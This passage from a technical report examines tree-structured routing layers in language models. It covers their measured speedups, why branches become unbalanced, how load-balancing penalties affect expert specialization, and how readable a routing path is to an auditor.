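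These runs do show what happens to an existing model when a developer replaces its blocks with trees. After further training on about a twelfth as much text as the original OPT had used, the converted model's perplexity on SlimPajama was 2 per cent worse than the original's at depth 4 and 8 per cent worse at depth 6.

### From less arithmetic to less time

A tree of depth 11 with 4,095 neurons does 341 times less arithmetic than a dense layer of the same size. Belcak and Wattenhofer measured a layer running 78 times faster than the fastest available dense code on a CPU, but the speedup over native dense code on a GPU was only 3.15 times. They also report a GPU speedup of about 40 times over a dense layer built from the same slower routines as the tree. *UltraSparseBERT* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2024) raised the GPU speedup over native dense code to 4.1 times.

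Sedghi and colleagues timed layers for larger models on one A100 GPU, where the dense layer took 3.03 milliseconds. The second column gives their estimate of the arithmetic, and the last column gives the speedup if time fell in proportion to the arithmetic.

| Depth | Arithmetic relative to dense | Time (ms) | Measured speedup | Speedup from arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 1.08 | 2.8× | 3.8× |
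| 6 | 9.5% | 0.35 | 8.7× | 10.5× |
| 13 | 0.16% | 0.57 | 5.3× | 625× |

Going from depth 6 to depth 13 removes nearly all the remaining arithmetic but makes the layer slower. The estimates include one level fewer than the sparsity figures for the same models, but this doesn't change the pattern.

Depth slows a tree layer because the result at each node determines which weights the next node needs, so the hardware can't start on the second node until it has finished the first. A tree of depth 13 requires thirteen of these steps in sequence. A GPU can compute thousands of a dense layer's neurons at once because they don't depend on each other. The tree layer takes roughly 0.05 milliseconds per level at both depth 6 and depth 13, which is consistent with waiting, rather than multiplication, taking up most of the time.

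Dense code also loads a block of weights into fast memory once and applies it to many tokens, whereas tokens on different branches of a tree need different weights. Sparse computation in general has this problem. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, from Sakana AI and NVIDIA, reports that over 95 per cent of feedforward neurons are inactive for any given word, but that current hardware is inefficient at skipping them. Its method reshapes the sparsity to suit the GPU. A binary tree leaves less room for this because it fixes the pattern of computation in advance.

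A faster layer also speeds up only part of the model. Sedghi and colleagues estimate that depth 13 removes 99 per cent of the arithmetic in the feedforward blocks but only 61 per cent in the whole model, because attention stays dense. If time is proportional to arithmetic, making the blocks 8.7 times faster makes the model about 2.2 times faster. Even if the blocks took no time, the model would be only about 2.6 times faster, so deeper trees could add little more speed. The measurements cover single layers, and Sedghi and colleagues present them as potential rather than as speedups ready for use.

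The tree structure doesn't make training faster. The training program of Sedghi and colleagues sets the unvisited nodes to zero only after doing the multiplications that the tree was supposed to avoid, and the next matrix multiplication still includes the zeros. The 2023 design with soft branches adds work, since each block of the vision transformer with depth-7 trees trained 255 neurons, compared with 128 in the dense one.

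A tree saves the most time over a flat gate when the experts are very small. Belcak and Wattenhofer timed both with experts of 32 neurons, running one expert per input, and varied the number of experts from 2 to 32,768. The tree was up to six times faster. With 32,768 experts, the flat gate computes a score for each one to select just 32 neurons, so nearly all its computation goes into choosing.

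In models with large experts, such as Kimi K3, trees might save more on communication between machines than on scoring. If each machine holds the experts under one branch, a confident decision near the root keeps a token's experts on few machines. This works only if experts that run together are also close together in the tree. In *BRANCH-MoE*, experts selected for the same input were 12 to 13 per cent closer than random pairs, while under flat gates the difference was at most 3.5 per cent. The effect is modest, and these figures measure distance in the tree rather than time saved.

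### Yggdrasil: less to read, more to store

Yggdrasil suits processing a single stream of symbols on one CPU core, where waiting matters less. Santoni compared it with other small models that read about the same number of weights at each step. The table shows results on enwik8, Wikipedia text that the models predict byte by byte. Fewer bits per byte are better.

| Model | Weights read per byte | Parameters stored | Microseconds per byte | Bits per byte |
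|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yggdrasil, small | 35,500 | 16.3 million | 1.4 | 1.667 |
| Yggdrasil, medium | 101,800 | 54.2 million | 2.5 | 1.559 |
| Yggdrasil, large | 329,500 | 195.4 million | 6.7 | 1.540 |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 318,400 | 357,200 | 20.2 | 1.885 |
| Transformer | 344,700 | 373,300 | 130.0 | 1.796 |
| DeltaProduct-2 (recurrent network) | 351,200 | 373,600 | not timed | 1.724 |
| Mamba-2 with a lookup memory | 330,700 | 195.7 million | not timed | 1.673 |

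The large model predicts the text better than any of the others and is three times faster than the GRU, the fastest of them. The small model also beats every dense model in the table while reading about a tenth as many weights. Results on human DNA are similar. The large model takes 5.8 microseconds per base, compared with 18.9 for the GRU, and all three sizes have lower error than the other models.

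Yggdrasil's large text model takes up 681 megabytes of storage, compared with about 1.5 megabytes for the dense models. Much of its advantage in accuracy comes from having so many parameters to choose from, regardless of how it chooses them. Mamba-2, another recurrent network, scored 1.896 bits without a lookup memory and 1.673 with one that brought its storage up to Yggdrasil's. The remaining gap of 0.133 bits between the two models is the better measure of what Yggdrasil's own design adds.

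Speed also depends on the memory system. The large model reads about 281 kilobytes per byte of text, which fits in the processor core's fast cache. When Santoni emptied the caches before every step, the time rose from 6.8 to 17.7 microseconds. On a GPU with a single stream, Yggdrasil took 80 microseconds per byte and Mamba-2 took 44. With 1,024 streams in parallel, the GPU could work on some streams while others waited for memory, and Yggdrasil processed the most text of any model tested.

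Depth adds little time in this design. With the same 54 million stored parameters, one tree of depth 12 ran faster than four layers with trees of depth 10. But this comparison used random weights and measured only speed. All the trained text models had trees of depth 10, so it is unclear how deeper trees would affect accuracy.

The ranking reverses when storage is limited. Santoni cites Transformer-XL, a dense model with 41 million parameters that achieves 1.06 bits per character on the same text. It has about a fifth as many parameters as the large Yggdrasil and predicts far better, but it uses all of its parameters at every step.

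## Why branches become unbalanced, and what balancing does

Many of the neurons in a tree layer are rarely used. Sedghi and colleagues trained their trees without a mechanism to spread tokens over the branches, then counted the visits to each path. In a tree of depth 5, which has 32 paths, one path received more than half of the visits, and another, in the opposite half of the tree, received over 15 per cent. The pattern was similar across model sizes, depths, datasets and tasks. The share of leaves that received no tokens was 1 per cent at depth 3, 5 per cent at depth 5 and 20 per cent at depth 7.

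### What imbalance does to the record

A log entry for a rare path gives more information than one for a common path. The information in bits is log₂(1/share), where the share is the fraction of all tokens that take the path. In a perfectly even tree of depth 5, every path has a share of 1/32, so each entry gives five bits. An entry for a path that half of all tokens take gives one bit, however deep the tree is.

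Averaging over all tokens gives the information in a typical entry. If one path takes 50 per cent of tokens, a second takes 15 and the other thirty share the rest evenly, the average is about 3.2 bits. The measured tree's average must be lower, because its two main paths took larger shares and the others were uneven too. The average also limits how much the path can reveal about anything else, such as whether a token belongs to a computer program. A layer with 64 trees like this would record 320 digits for each token, but these would hold at most about 200 bits of information, and fewer if the trees repeat each other's decisions.

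An auditor would learn most from the rare paths, since a path taken by one token in a thousand carries about ten bits of information. Rare paths are also the hardest to describe reliably. In a log of a million tokens, a path taken by one token in 100,000 appears about ten times, which is too few to test a description.

### How one branch wins

Sedghi and colleagues trace the imbalance to GELU, the activation function in each node. Their explanation has four steps:

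1. Training computes how a small change in the node's activation would change the loss.
2. To get the gradient for the node's score, it multiplies this value by the slope of GELU. The slope is 1.08 at a score of 1 but only −0.08 at a score of −1, so positive scores pass the gradient on almost unchanged and negative scores damp it.
3. Tokens with positive scores therefore dominate the updates to the node's weights. If their gradients mostly have the same sign, the node's average score drifts.
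4. The sign of the score picks the branch, so the drift sends more and more tokens the same way. Nodes on the other branch have fewer tokens to learn from, and some end up with none.

Nothing in training corrects the split, because the branching step itself passes no gradient.

A moderate drift in a node's average score is enough to unbalance its branches. If the scores follow a normal distribution, as they roughly did in the experiments, a node whose average is half a standard deviation from zero sends 69 per cent of its tokens one way. At 1.13 standard deviations it sends 87 per cent, and five such decisions in a row put half of all tokens on one path.

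The little direct evidence for this account comes from a toy experiment with batches of 10,000 inputs. After an early phase, the gradient arriving at one randomly chosen node was almost always negative. The account depends on the gradient keeping the same sign but does not explain why it would. The node's scores were also still centered near zero after training, which would mean a nearly even split rather than the imbalance that the gradient is supposed to cause.

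### Moving the activation function

Better evidence comes from changing the layer. In a second version, Sedghi and colleagues add up the raw contributions of the visited nodes and apply GELU once, to the total:

y = GELU( output bias + sum over trees and levels of z × (output weights) )

The gradient for a node's score no longer depends on the score's sign. Tokens spread much more evenly over the paths without a balancing penalty, but the model predicts text less well.

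| Tree depth | Perplexity, GELU at each node | Perplexity, GELU after the sum | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 15% |
| 5 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 8% |
| 7 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 3% |

Sedghi and colleagues describe the balanced version as slightly worse. That is fair at depth 7, where the difference is not much larger than the variation between runs. At depth 3, however, balancing reduces performance more than replacing the dense block with trees did. They suggest that dividing resources evenly may not be best for language.

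The comparison cannot settle that, because moving GELU also restricts what the layer can compute. For the earlier token with scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 2.0, the three nodes now contribute (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−2, 2). These add up to (−1, 1), which GELU turns into (−0.159, 0.841). GELU's output is never below about −0.17, so the layer can raise the entries of a token's vector but can hardly lower them. An ordinary feedforward block has no such limit. The limit could account for much of the loss, which would fit with perplexity staying near 30 at every depth. A dense block with GELU in the same position would be a useful test, but the comparison does not include one.

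With this change, a node with a negative score can add as much as any other, as the second node does here. A digit of 0 in a path therefore no longer means that the node added almost nothing.

### Removing the paths that few tokens take

If imbalance does little harm, a developer can delete the idle parts of the tree. Sedghi and colleagues removed the least-used nodes from trained models with 125 million parameters. Trees of depth 7 could lose up to 40 per cent of their nodes without a significant drop in performance, while shallower trees and the balanced version tolerated less pruning. Many of the deleted nodes were still in occasional use. Leaves make up about half of a tree's nodes, so if 20 per cent of the leaves are dead, they account for only about 10 per cent of all nodes.

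Pruning mainly saves memory, since most tokens never visited these nodes. It also leaves an auditor with fewer paths to describe. But it can harm predictions on rare tokens while barely changing average perplexity. If the deleted paths served one token in a thousand, and the loss on those tokens rose by one unit, perplexity would rise by only 0.1 per cent. Anyone who cares about unusual inputs has to test them separately.

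Other models also concentrate their routing. *What's in a Tree?* (2026) studies small language models that merge the pieces of a text step by step, in an order that routers choose for the whole sequence. The routers came to use just a few orders, despite a bias meant to even out their use, and about 95 per cent of the merge operations could be removed without meaningfully changing performance. The experiments cannot rule out that this concentration came from the random starting weights or from how the routers train, rather than from the structure of language.

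There is a theoretical case for leaving use uneven. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, generate data from a known number of clusters and fit more experts than there are clusters. When the model is free to learn how much weight each expert gets, routing concentrates on about the true number of experts, and the rest can go without loss of accuracy. Load-balancing penalties spread the routing out again and spoil the pruning. The reason is visible in a measure called the effective number of experts:

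effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares of all experts)

In an idealized case, the usual penalty equals the number of experts divided by this effective number, so it is lowest when all experts are used equally, regardless of how many experts the data need. The formula gives at most about 3.6 effective paths out of 32 for the depth-5 tree. But the simulated data have clean, well-separated clusters, and text may not. The result also doesn't show that a lopsided tree has found the right number of paths, because the drift explanation does not depend on the structure of the data.

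### Penalties for uneven use

Most developers of mixture-of-experts models try to even out the load. An expert that receives few tokens learns slowly and may never catch up, and an overloaded one keeps other machines waiting. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty proportional to the square of the load's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation across experts divided by its mean). They also had to start training with roughly equal loads, because a badly overloaded expert could exhaust a GPU's memory before the penalty took effect.

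Trees allow a separate penalty at each node. Frosst and Hinton needed one because some nodes in their soft trees got stuck sending nearly everything to one side, where the gradient is almost zero. Their penalty is:

penalty = −λ × sum over nodes of [ 0.5 log α + 0.5 log(1 − α) ]

Here α is the average probability of taking the right branch, over the inputs that reach the node, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The bracket grows steeply in magnitude as α approaches 0 or 1, which pushes a stuck node back toward an even split. The penalty improved accuracy, and it worked better when its strength halved with each level down the tree. Since each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, halving gives every level the same total weight.

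An even average does not guarantee that the node decides anything. A node that gives every input a probability of 0.5 satisfies the penalty just as well as one that sends half of the inputs firmly each way. Fast feedforward networks therefore need a hardening term as well as a balancing one. *Enhancing Fast Feed Forward Networks with Load Balancing* uses both, with this balancing term for a tree of depth d:

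balance term = 2^d × sum over leaves of (fraction of inputs sent to the leaf) × (average probability of the leaf)

The training program applies this term in the first phase, then switches it off and triples the weight on hardening. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the largest gains were 13.0 points in training accuracy (79.7 to 92.7 per cent) and 2.5 points in test accuracy (83.3 to 85.8). The paper reports these as absolute gains of 16.3 and 3 per cent, but those figures are relative.

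Even these gains may come partly from the longer training schedule, because most of the unbalanced results are from the original fast feedforward paper. For the three tree shapes where the team trained its own baseline, balancing raised test accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Balancing did make results consistent across runs for some shapes. With four-neuron leaves on Fashion-MNIST, the worst of ten runs was within 0.9 points of the best.

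The master leaf, the small network that processes every image, brought larger gains on handwritten digits. With four-neuron leaves, test accuracy was 91.3 per cent with balancing alone and 94.7 per cent with both balancing and the master leaf. The layer's output becomes k × (tree output) + (1 − k) × (master leaf output), where k is between 0 and 1 and is learned during training. A smaller k limits the harm from a poor choice of leaf, but it also means that the path explains less of the output.

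Molodtsov and colleagues use two opposing loss terms in Hi-MoE, the grouped model that runs experts from every group for every token. One adds the squared weights of the selected experts to the loss, which encourages even use of the groups. The other subtracts the squared probabilities of all the experts, which encourages decisive choices within each group. Tests on the billion-parameter language model separate the effects of the two terms. The last column is the coefficient of variation, so lower values mean more even use.

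| Version | Perplexity | Variation in expert load |
|---|---|---|
| Groups only | 2.977 | 0.25 |
| With the decisiveness term | 2.960 | 0.27 |
| With the evenness term | 2.972 | 0.21 |
| With both | 2.950 | 0.23 |

The decisiveness term accounts for most of the improvement in prediction, and the evenness term accounts for the improvement in balance. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison with OLMoE, the variation in load fell from 0.257 to 0.153.

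Molodtsov and colleagues warn that forcing evenness across groups can make them redundant, because groups that train on similar mixtures of tokens may learn the same functions. The penalty also pushes each token's own group weights towards evenness, although keeping the GPUs equally busy requires only that the totals over many tokens be even. The more even a token's weights are, the less a reader can learn about the token from them.

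### A category that covers a tenth of the text

Perfect balance maximizes the number of bits in a path, but those bits may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Suppose 10 per cent of tokens are computer code and a penalty forces the root to send exactly half of all tokens each way. Even if every code token goes right, code makes up only a fifth of the tokens on the right. As a description of the right branch, "computer code" therefore has an F1 score of 0.33, half of what a judge would get by always answering "yes".

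An uneven root could send code right and everything else left. Its digit would carry only 0.47 bits of information, all of it about code. The even root's digit carries a full bit, but only 0.11 bits of that are about code.

Frosst and Hinton weakened the balancing penalty with depth because a node near the leaves of their trees may have only two classes left to separate, in unequal proportions, and forcing an even split there could reduce accuracy. Language models may have the same problem at the root as well, since common categories of text need not divide into two equal groups.

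In language, a few tokens are extremely frequent and most are rare, roughly following a Zipf distribution, and *CRAFT* (2026) attributes overloaded experts partly to this pattern. Under an exact Zipf distribution over 50,000 tokens, the most frequent token would make up about 9 per cent of the text and the top ten about 26 per cent. Sedghi and colleagues suggest that their trees' skewed paths may suit such data. But if the skew comes from GELU, the busiest path need not handle the most common words, even though the skew resembles the distribution of words.

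A deep, even tree can still isolate a small category lower down. At depth 5, each leaf receives about 3 per cent of tokens, so code could fill three leaves and part of a fourth. An auditor could recognize code from that set of leaves, but not from any single decision unless the leaves were close together in the tree.

*BRANCH-MoE* uses a gentler rule that leaves room for uneven categories. Each node subtracts the average score of the tokens that reach it, each weighted by its probability of getting there:

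centered score = score − average score of arriving tokens

The rule needs no penalty, and it is guaranteed to prevent branches from receiving too few tokens when the nodes are linear and the data is "log-concave", a class that includes the normal distribution but excludes data with several separate clumps. Under these conditions, a hard cut through the average leaves at least 37 per cent of tokens on each side.

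When scores are clumped, a cut at the average can divide the data unevenly, which is an advantage here. Suppose 10 per cent of the text is code, and a node scores code at 10 and everything else at 0. The average is 1, so the cut separates code from the rest perfectly. A rule that required equal halves would have to split the other text. *BRANCH-MoE* reports balanced loads with 16 experts on tabular data, so it is still unknown whether its nodes would find such categories in language.

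### Strength and scope in flat mixtures

Experiments with flat gates show that balancing can erase specialization, mainly because of the set of tokens over which the penalty evens out expert use. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that common training software computes the penalty separately for each micro-batch, the few passages that one GPU processes at a time. If those passages are all code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code over every expert. The researchers instead counted expert use across the global batch, which mixes hundreds of passages from different sources.

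In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, counting expert use over 512 passages instead of 4 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038. Cutting the penalty to an eighth of its strength while still counting over 4 passages lowered perplexity only to 8.159. In a control experiment, counting expert use on a random sample from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch, gave a perplexity of 8.041, so the benefit came from the variety of the tokens rather than their number.

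Experts also specialized more with global balancing. Many had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics with narrow balancing. Under global balancing, several kinds of Chinese text also shared frequently selected experts that code hardly used. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selection frequencies without more rigorous validation, so these results do not show what the experts compute.

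It also matters when global balancing begins. In a longer run of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with narrow balancing and 7.199 with global balancing from the start. Switching from narrow to global after 10,000 steps achieved less than 60 per cent of that improvement, with a perplexity of 7.283. An auditor therefore has reason to ask how the developer balanced the router early in training, even if the settings later changed. Global balancing can still leave individual GPUs overloaded, and it slowed training of a 43-billion-parameter model by 5.8 per cent.

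Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, measured the conflict more directly by training 98 small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. They defined "routing purity" as the largest share of an expert's tokens that came from one language, averaged across experts. When they balanced over one sequence at a time, weakening the penalty raised purity but left some experts underused. Balancing over more sequences allowed both high purity and balanced use of experts, and the choice among four balancing methods made little difference. In models with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over more sequences again improved prediction, most of all on specialized text such as scientific papers and mathematics.

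Falke and colleagues also built a router that sends each language to its own four experts. It worked best when it applied this rule to only about half of the tokens and let digits, punctuation and other tokens shared across languages go to any expert. Applying the rule to every token gave the worst results.

*EMO* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a model that restricts each document's tokens to a limited pool of experts. Narrow balancing worked against this restriction, but global balancing was largely compatible with it because different documents can use different experts.

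A wider scope should help trees for the same reason. Frosst and Hinton had already widened it by averaging branch use over longer periods at deeper nodes, which see fewer examples. But *BRANCH-MoE* centers its scores on the current batch during training. If a batch were all code, the root would split the code around that batch's average, even if the long-run average used after training would send all of it down one branch.

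But changing the scope of balancing cannot remove its conflict with specialization at a node that must split tokens evenly. Falke and colleagues gave their eight languages equal amounts of text to avoid this conflict, and a perfectly even tree of depth 3 could also separate those languages. If code instead makes up 10 per cent of the tokens, a flat gate can reserve 16 of 160 experts for it and still give every expert an equal load. A binary root has only two branches, so if each must take half of the tokens, neither can be reserved for code. A developer could set a target of 10 and 90 per cent, but would have to know in advance which category to expect at that node.

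## What one decision and one path tell a reader

A decision in a tree router records which side of a plane a token's vector lies on. The plane is the set of vectors that give the node a score of zero. A digit of 1 therefore has an exact mathematical meaning, but somebody has to examine the tokens on each side and work out what they have in common before it has a meaning in words.

A node's weights reveal little about what its decision means. In the worked example of the simplified fast feedforward layer, the root had weights (0.5, −0.5) and a bias of −0.5, and the token's vector was (2, −1), which gave a score of 1. Rotating the space by 90 degrees changes the vector to (1, 2) and the weights to (0.5, 0.5), but the score is still 1. If the rest of the network is rotated in the same way, every text gets the same output as before. A reader who attached a meaning to the minus sign in the second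 weight would therefore have been interpreting the choice of axes. That choice has some effect in real transformers, but their axes are still unlabeled. Frosst and Hinton's pixel weights did not have this problem, because each weight applied to a known pixel.

### Routers whose tests have names

Some routers avoid the problem by using only inputs that people can read. *Routing Without Embeddings* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a different job. It tries to send each whole query to whichever of several language models will answer it best.

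The router takes 128 numbers as input, each computed from the matches of one regular expression (a text search pattern), such as their count, their frequency per word or the length of the longest match. For example, counting the digits in "Add 17 and 8." gives 3.

To find useful patterns, Lu and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal vectors as combinations of a few active features out of many. They grouped 16,384 of these features into 128 families. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote patterns to track how often each family was active, and revised them after seeing how well they worked. Its instructions ruled out ordinary content words, so the patterns detect digits, brackets, capitals, layout and programming keywords rather than topics. On new documents they track the families only roughly, with an average rank correlation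 of 0.47. The router uses only the patterns, never the hidden features, so this rough match doesn't make it less readable.

Extra-Trees, a collection of decision trees, takes the 128 numbers and predicts how well each candidate model would do. Each node in these trees compares one feature with a threshold, with a test such as "more than three digits". Of the five predictors that Lu and colleagues tried on the features, the tree-based ones did best. Methods that look for similar earlier queries did worse, probably because a single measure of distance makes little sense across counts and ratios. The scores below are averages over four benchmarks.

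| How the model is chosen | Average score of its answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single model, no routing | 73.50 |
| Word and character frequencies | 75.70 |
| 32 named features | 76.06 |
| 128 named features | 76.43 |
| Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, the best neural encoder tested | 76.41 |

Replacing unreadable vectors with named features therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it cut the typical routing time from 19.5 milliseconds for a small neural encoder on a GPU to 2.2 milliseconds on a CPU. But routing of any kind gained only about three points here, so there was little room for richer vectors to do better. The benchmarks also mix queries from sources with very different formats, such as long stories and short numerical questions, so some of the router's success may come from recognizing the source.

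A named test such as "more than three digits" describes exactly what a node did, but it doesn't explain why one model handles such queries better than another. The final prediction also combines the outputs of many trees, so no single path produces it.

Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues (2022) keep more of the whole decision readable in *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning*. Their model takes tables with named columns and uses a linear gate to pick one of a few small decision trees. That tree alone makes the prediction, because they consider a combination of several trees too hard to follow. One version of the gate uses only two columns, so a reader can see its regions on a flat plot. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chatterjee, Dey and Bose, 2026) extends the design with experts that draw straight or curved boundaries,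 so the choice of expert also indicates what shape of rule suits that part of the data.

The inputs to a tree router inside a language model have no named columns, but they may still encode the properties that Lu and colleagues named. They trained linear models to recover the 128 feature values from the vectors that Qwen2.5 models produce for a query. The linear models explained 61 per cent of the variation with the smallest Qwen model and 75 per cent with the largest. A tree node is also a linear test, so a node could in principle split tokens by a property such as the density of digits. However, the vectors in this experiment represented whole queries rather than single tokens, and even if a suitable plane exists, training won't necessarily lead any node to use it.

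### What the designers of tree layers offer as evidence

Belcak and Wattenhofer list interpretability among the uses of a fast feedforward network's regions. They tell developers who mainly want to divide the input space to choose a depth that gives the desired number of regions, then make each leaf at least as wide as the original layer divided by that number. Replacing a layer of 3,072 neurons with 32 regions, for example, requires a depth of 5 and at least 96 neurons per leaf. Training then determines where the regions lie in the input space.

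"Fast Feedforward Networks" compares its tree to a k-d tree, a standard way of sorting points by repeatedly dividing space. An ordinary k-d tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so each test is easy to state if the coordinates have names. A fast feedforward node can use all the coordinates at once, which makes its test more flexible but no easier to put into words.

The picture in the 2026 paper comes closer to showing a readable division. Sedghi and colleagues also drew every routing boundary for their checkerboard problem as a line across the board, so readers can compare the lines with the squares.

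That comparison is possible because each point has only two coordinates and the reader knows the pattern in advance. Neither is true of a token's vector in a language model. Even for the checkerboard, Sedghi and colleagues don't report how often a region contains squares of only one color, which would be a simple measure of whether the regions mean anything.

The two papers include sample outputs from their 1.3-billion-parameter models for a prompt about the two meanings of "bank", but they don't show the paths taken. The answers are confused, as one would expect from small models with little training. If "bank" took one path beside "paycheck" and another beside "river", that would be some evidence of a readable decision. Neither paper attaches a tested label to a node or leaf in a trained language model, so their case for readability is based on the router's structure.

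### Nodes as neurons

Models without trees may provide better evidence, because every node in the simplified layer is a single neuron, and researchers have spent years trying to describe single neurons in ordinary networks. Until recently, most believed that neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

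*I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay's main estimates, which count the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata judged that about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. The essay reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

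Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a 2023 project had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of its neurons, while Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. As thezvi points out about the headline figure of 90 per cent, such jumps do not compare like with like, because the tools, the models and the standard for success all changed.

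One of the essay's examples is a neuron in an old image model that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed shapes, though researchers often cited it as proof of arbitrary mixing. The Hindustan Times gives some correct predictions based on this description: the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that rounded shapes push the neuron's response in the opposite direction. A node with these weights and a well-placed boundary would be unusually easy to read, because its branches could be labelled "pointed" and "rounded".

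Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. How much this matters depends on the level of description. In an example from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a unit that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. For a routing node, a practical choice is the level whose description most accurately predicts which branch new tokens take.

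*DUNE* (2026) shows three neurons with mixed meanings in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third had the highest automatic interpretability score of the three, 0.93, so a high score does not rule out mixed meanings. But these are three examples from a very small model, and Cammarata argues that neurons become narrower and easier to recognize as models grow.

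Separate evidence supports treating neurons as a sensible unit of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder. They used this to trace which neurons cause a given behavior. A short list of causes is useful to an auditor, but it can contain neurons that nobody can name.

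For Cammarata's findings to carry over to tree nodes, a neuron's function would also have to explain where its score crosses zero, because a routing decision depends only on the score's sign. People usually describe a neuron from the tokens that activate it strongly, and the essay allows that it may have some other use at low activations. Suppose a node's scores are normally distributed around zero, and a description perfectly picks out the tokens that score more than two standard deviations above zero. Those are 2.3 per cent of all tokens, while 50 per cent go right, so the description would have an F1 score of only about 0.09 for the right branch.

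Neurons that detect narrow features also suit some positions in a tree better than others. Cammarata describes a neuron that detects "iy" and grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". A neuron like this should respond to very few tokens. At the root, it could send nearly every token to the same side, and the log would usually record only that the rare feature was absent.

The skewed tree of Sedghi and colleagues may be an example. Its busiest path at depth 5 was the leftmost one. By their routing rule, that path is 00000, so all five deciding neurons had negative scores and were nearly off. Even with a perfect description of each neuron, a reader would learn five things that the token was not. (Their explanation of the imbalance has the scores drifting upwards, which under the same rule would favor the right-hand branches, so it does not fit this result.)

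A node below the root also learns only from the tokens that reach it, so its description may be valid only for those tokens. Frosst and Hinton's test for an 8, for example, made sense only because the nodes above had removed most other digits. Descriptions of neurons in a dense layer don't need this limit, because those neurons learn from every token. The comparison with ordinary neurons works only for the simplified layer. In the 2023 design, the node neurons add nothing to the output, so training shapes them differently.

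### When the reason is shorter than the path

Even if every node on a path has a good description, joining the descriptions with "and" can greatly overstate the reason for the outcome, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*.

Take a tree that tests whether a token is inside a quotation, then whether it is a number, and suppose that two of its leaves can hold the same expert:

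| Inside a quotation? | A number? | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 |
| yes | no | 4 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| no | no | 2 |

A number inside a quotation takes the path "quotation and number", but the quotation doesn't affect which expert it reaches, because all numbers go to expert 5. An auditor who read the path literally might wrongly conclude that the model treats quoted numbers specially.

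A path can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree checks ten properties in turn and sends a token to expert 5 as soon as it finds one. A token that has only the tenth property takes a path with ten conditions, but nine are irrelevant because the tenth property is enough to send it to expert 5. Izza and colleagues prove that such redundancy can occur even in the smallest possible tree for a task, and that only a very restricted class of functions allows a tree without any. In their experiments, they found it in trees from several learning algorithms and in trees built to be as small as possible.

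Textbook trees can also contain irrelevant conditions. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) examines a tree from a book by Z.-H. Zhou that classifies drawings as crosses or circles. The tree first tests whether y is above 0.73 and, if it isn't, whether x is above 0.64. Of its three paths, the one with low y and high x contains an irrelevant condition. A high x leads to the same class whatever y is, so this path doesn't need the condition on y. The paper names x as the irrelevant value, but that must be a slip, since x separates this path from the one with low y and low x.

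A program can remove the unneeded conditions from a path. It drops one condition and restores it only if some path to a different result is compatible with the conditions that remain, then tries the next. Izza and colleagues give several fast algorithms for finding such reduced reasons, and report that the running time is negligible in practice.

How far this applies to a tree router depends on what counts as the result. Frosst and Hinton's digit tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves for ten classes, so many paths lead to the same answer and many conditions on a path can be irrelevant. In a language model, each leaf usually has its own expert or neuron. A condition is then irrelevant to the choice of expert only if the other conditions imply it. For example, if a path requires a number to exceed 1 and later to exceed 3, the first condition is irrelevant. Ten planes in a space of 7,168 dimensions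 will almost always be independent, which makes every combination of answers possible. Dropping any condition would then include vectors that go to another expert, so the whole path is needed to explain why a particular expert ran.

Conditions can still be irrelevant to the model's output, as when the two experts below a node are nearly the same. The algorithms for exact redundancy would miss this, because two trained experts are never identical. An auditor would have to choose a tolerance, for example by ignoring a decision if flipping it changes the next word's probability by less than one percentage point. The shortened path would be an empirical result for the tested text, without the guarantee of a logical proof.

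Izza and colleagues also consider "why not" questions, which may be more natural for an auditor. In the eight-expert tree, the token with path 101 missed expert 4 only because of its last decision. To reach expert 1, whose code is 001, it would have had to go left at the root and then take the correct branches at two nodes that never ran. A log of the path contains no scores for those two nodes, so the auditor would have to compute them to fully explain why the token missed expert 1.

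### One path or the whole tree

In a balanced binary tree of depth 5, following one path requires reading five descriptions, while understanding the whole tree requires reading 31. At depth 10, those numbers are 10 and 1,023. A tree can therefore be manageable for someone investigating one token but too large for someone who wants to know everything the router does.

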